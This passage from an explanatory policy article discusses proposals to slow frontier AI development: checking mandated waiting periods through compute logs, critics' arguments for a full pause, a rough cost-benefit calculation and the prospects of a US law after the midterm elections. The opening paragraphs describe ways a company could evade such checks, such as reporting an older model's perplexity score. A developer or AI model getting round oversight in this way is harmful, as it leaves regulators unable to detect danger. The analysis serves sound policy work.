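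Checking a waiting period should be easier than checking a date that only the company knew. Embedded evaluators could search the computer logs for research jobs listed under the new model's name. The exemption for safety research would be harder to check, because a better way to monitor a model's reasoning may also be a better way to train it. A perplexity limit would need similar checks, since a company could report the score of an older version.

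None of this would work in a country that kept inspectors out. Amodei accepts that any agreement with an authoritarian government has to deal with secret cheating.

### Who gains from a limit, and what it delays

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, fears that the largest companies would write the rules for frontier developers and shut out everyone else. In remarks reported by Freedom Bunker, he also complains that Amodei writes pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. The first objection is strong against expensive tests and audits, which large companies can afford more easily. It is weaker against a waiting period, because a small company still catching up isn't advancing the frontier and wouldn't have to wait. The concern about officials is a reason to fix the length of the wait in the statute and make officials justify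 any extension.

Slower progress also delays the benefits of AI. Amodei hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within ten years, and writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. A waiting period would delay these benefits less than a pause would, since doctors and scientists could use a new model immediately for anything except building its successor.

Suppose that advanced AI would bring steady benefits for 50 years, and that a catastrophe would destroy all of them. By this rough calculation, a delay of 126 days would lose about 0.7 percent of the benefits, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.7 percentage points. People who doubt that AI could cause a catastrophe will reasonably reject even that loss, and anyone who dies during the delay would miss the benefits entirely.

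### The case for a full pause

Many of Amodei's critics think he asks for too little. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI says that nothing in the plan would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating". Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down slightly is no substitute for stopping. He argues that even if AI needed six more generations after self-improvement took off to reach a critical level of capability, a 14-day wait for each, or 84 days in total, would be far too little.

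Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to the checkpoints. They argue that nobody can yet reliably determine how dangerous a model will become, so officials who approved models one at a time would be endorsing companies' decisions to continue.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, their colleague Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is far shorter, so he wants the United States to pause research soon and then try hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have the United States resume as slowly as the race allowed. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano, who predicted gradual progress in his debate with Yudkowsky, also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

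Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei should say whether he would support a pause that included every country. If he would, he and Lifland disagree mainly about diplomacy. Otherwise, they disagree about how close researchers are to making superintelligence safe, which more time for regulators would not settle.

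### Congress after the November elections

The midterm elections improved the prospects for a federal law, but probably not enough for a strong one. Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate from January 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, a group that gives advice on careers and AI risk. A bill needs 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so a united Democratic party would still need the votes of four Republicans. That looks possible, because several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn, have led efforts to regulate AI, and almost 80 percent of Republican voters want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development.

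President Trump opposes broad restrictions and can veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Vetoes could block every strong bill until his term ends in January 2029. If capability doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold over the two years of this Congress.

Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours describes several ways around a veto. Congress could pass popular measures, such as better protection for model weights or mandatory incident reports, with majorities large enough to override it. It could add money for CAISI to a defence bill that a president can hardly refuse to sign. The Senate could reject nominees, and committees in both houses could make company staff testify under oath. These steps would help officials notice and respond to danger, but Wiblin doesn't expect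 any of them to slow development enough.

The companies' lobbying may also matter. Amodei has promised to make his five principles one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI replies that Anthropic has so far backed only one federal bill, an industry draft from October that would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. He proposes writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

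Wiblin guesses that Congress won't override a veto of a bill imposing a real slowdown until another incident shocks people at least as much as the Hugging Face attack did. Legislators might then have only days or weeks to act, so he wants people to draft good bills now. Drafters of a waiting-period bill could decide in advance what counts as a new model, which research is exempt and who may read the logs.
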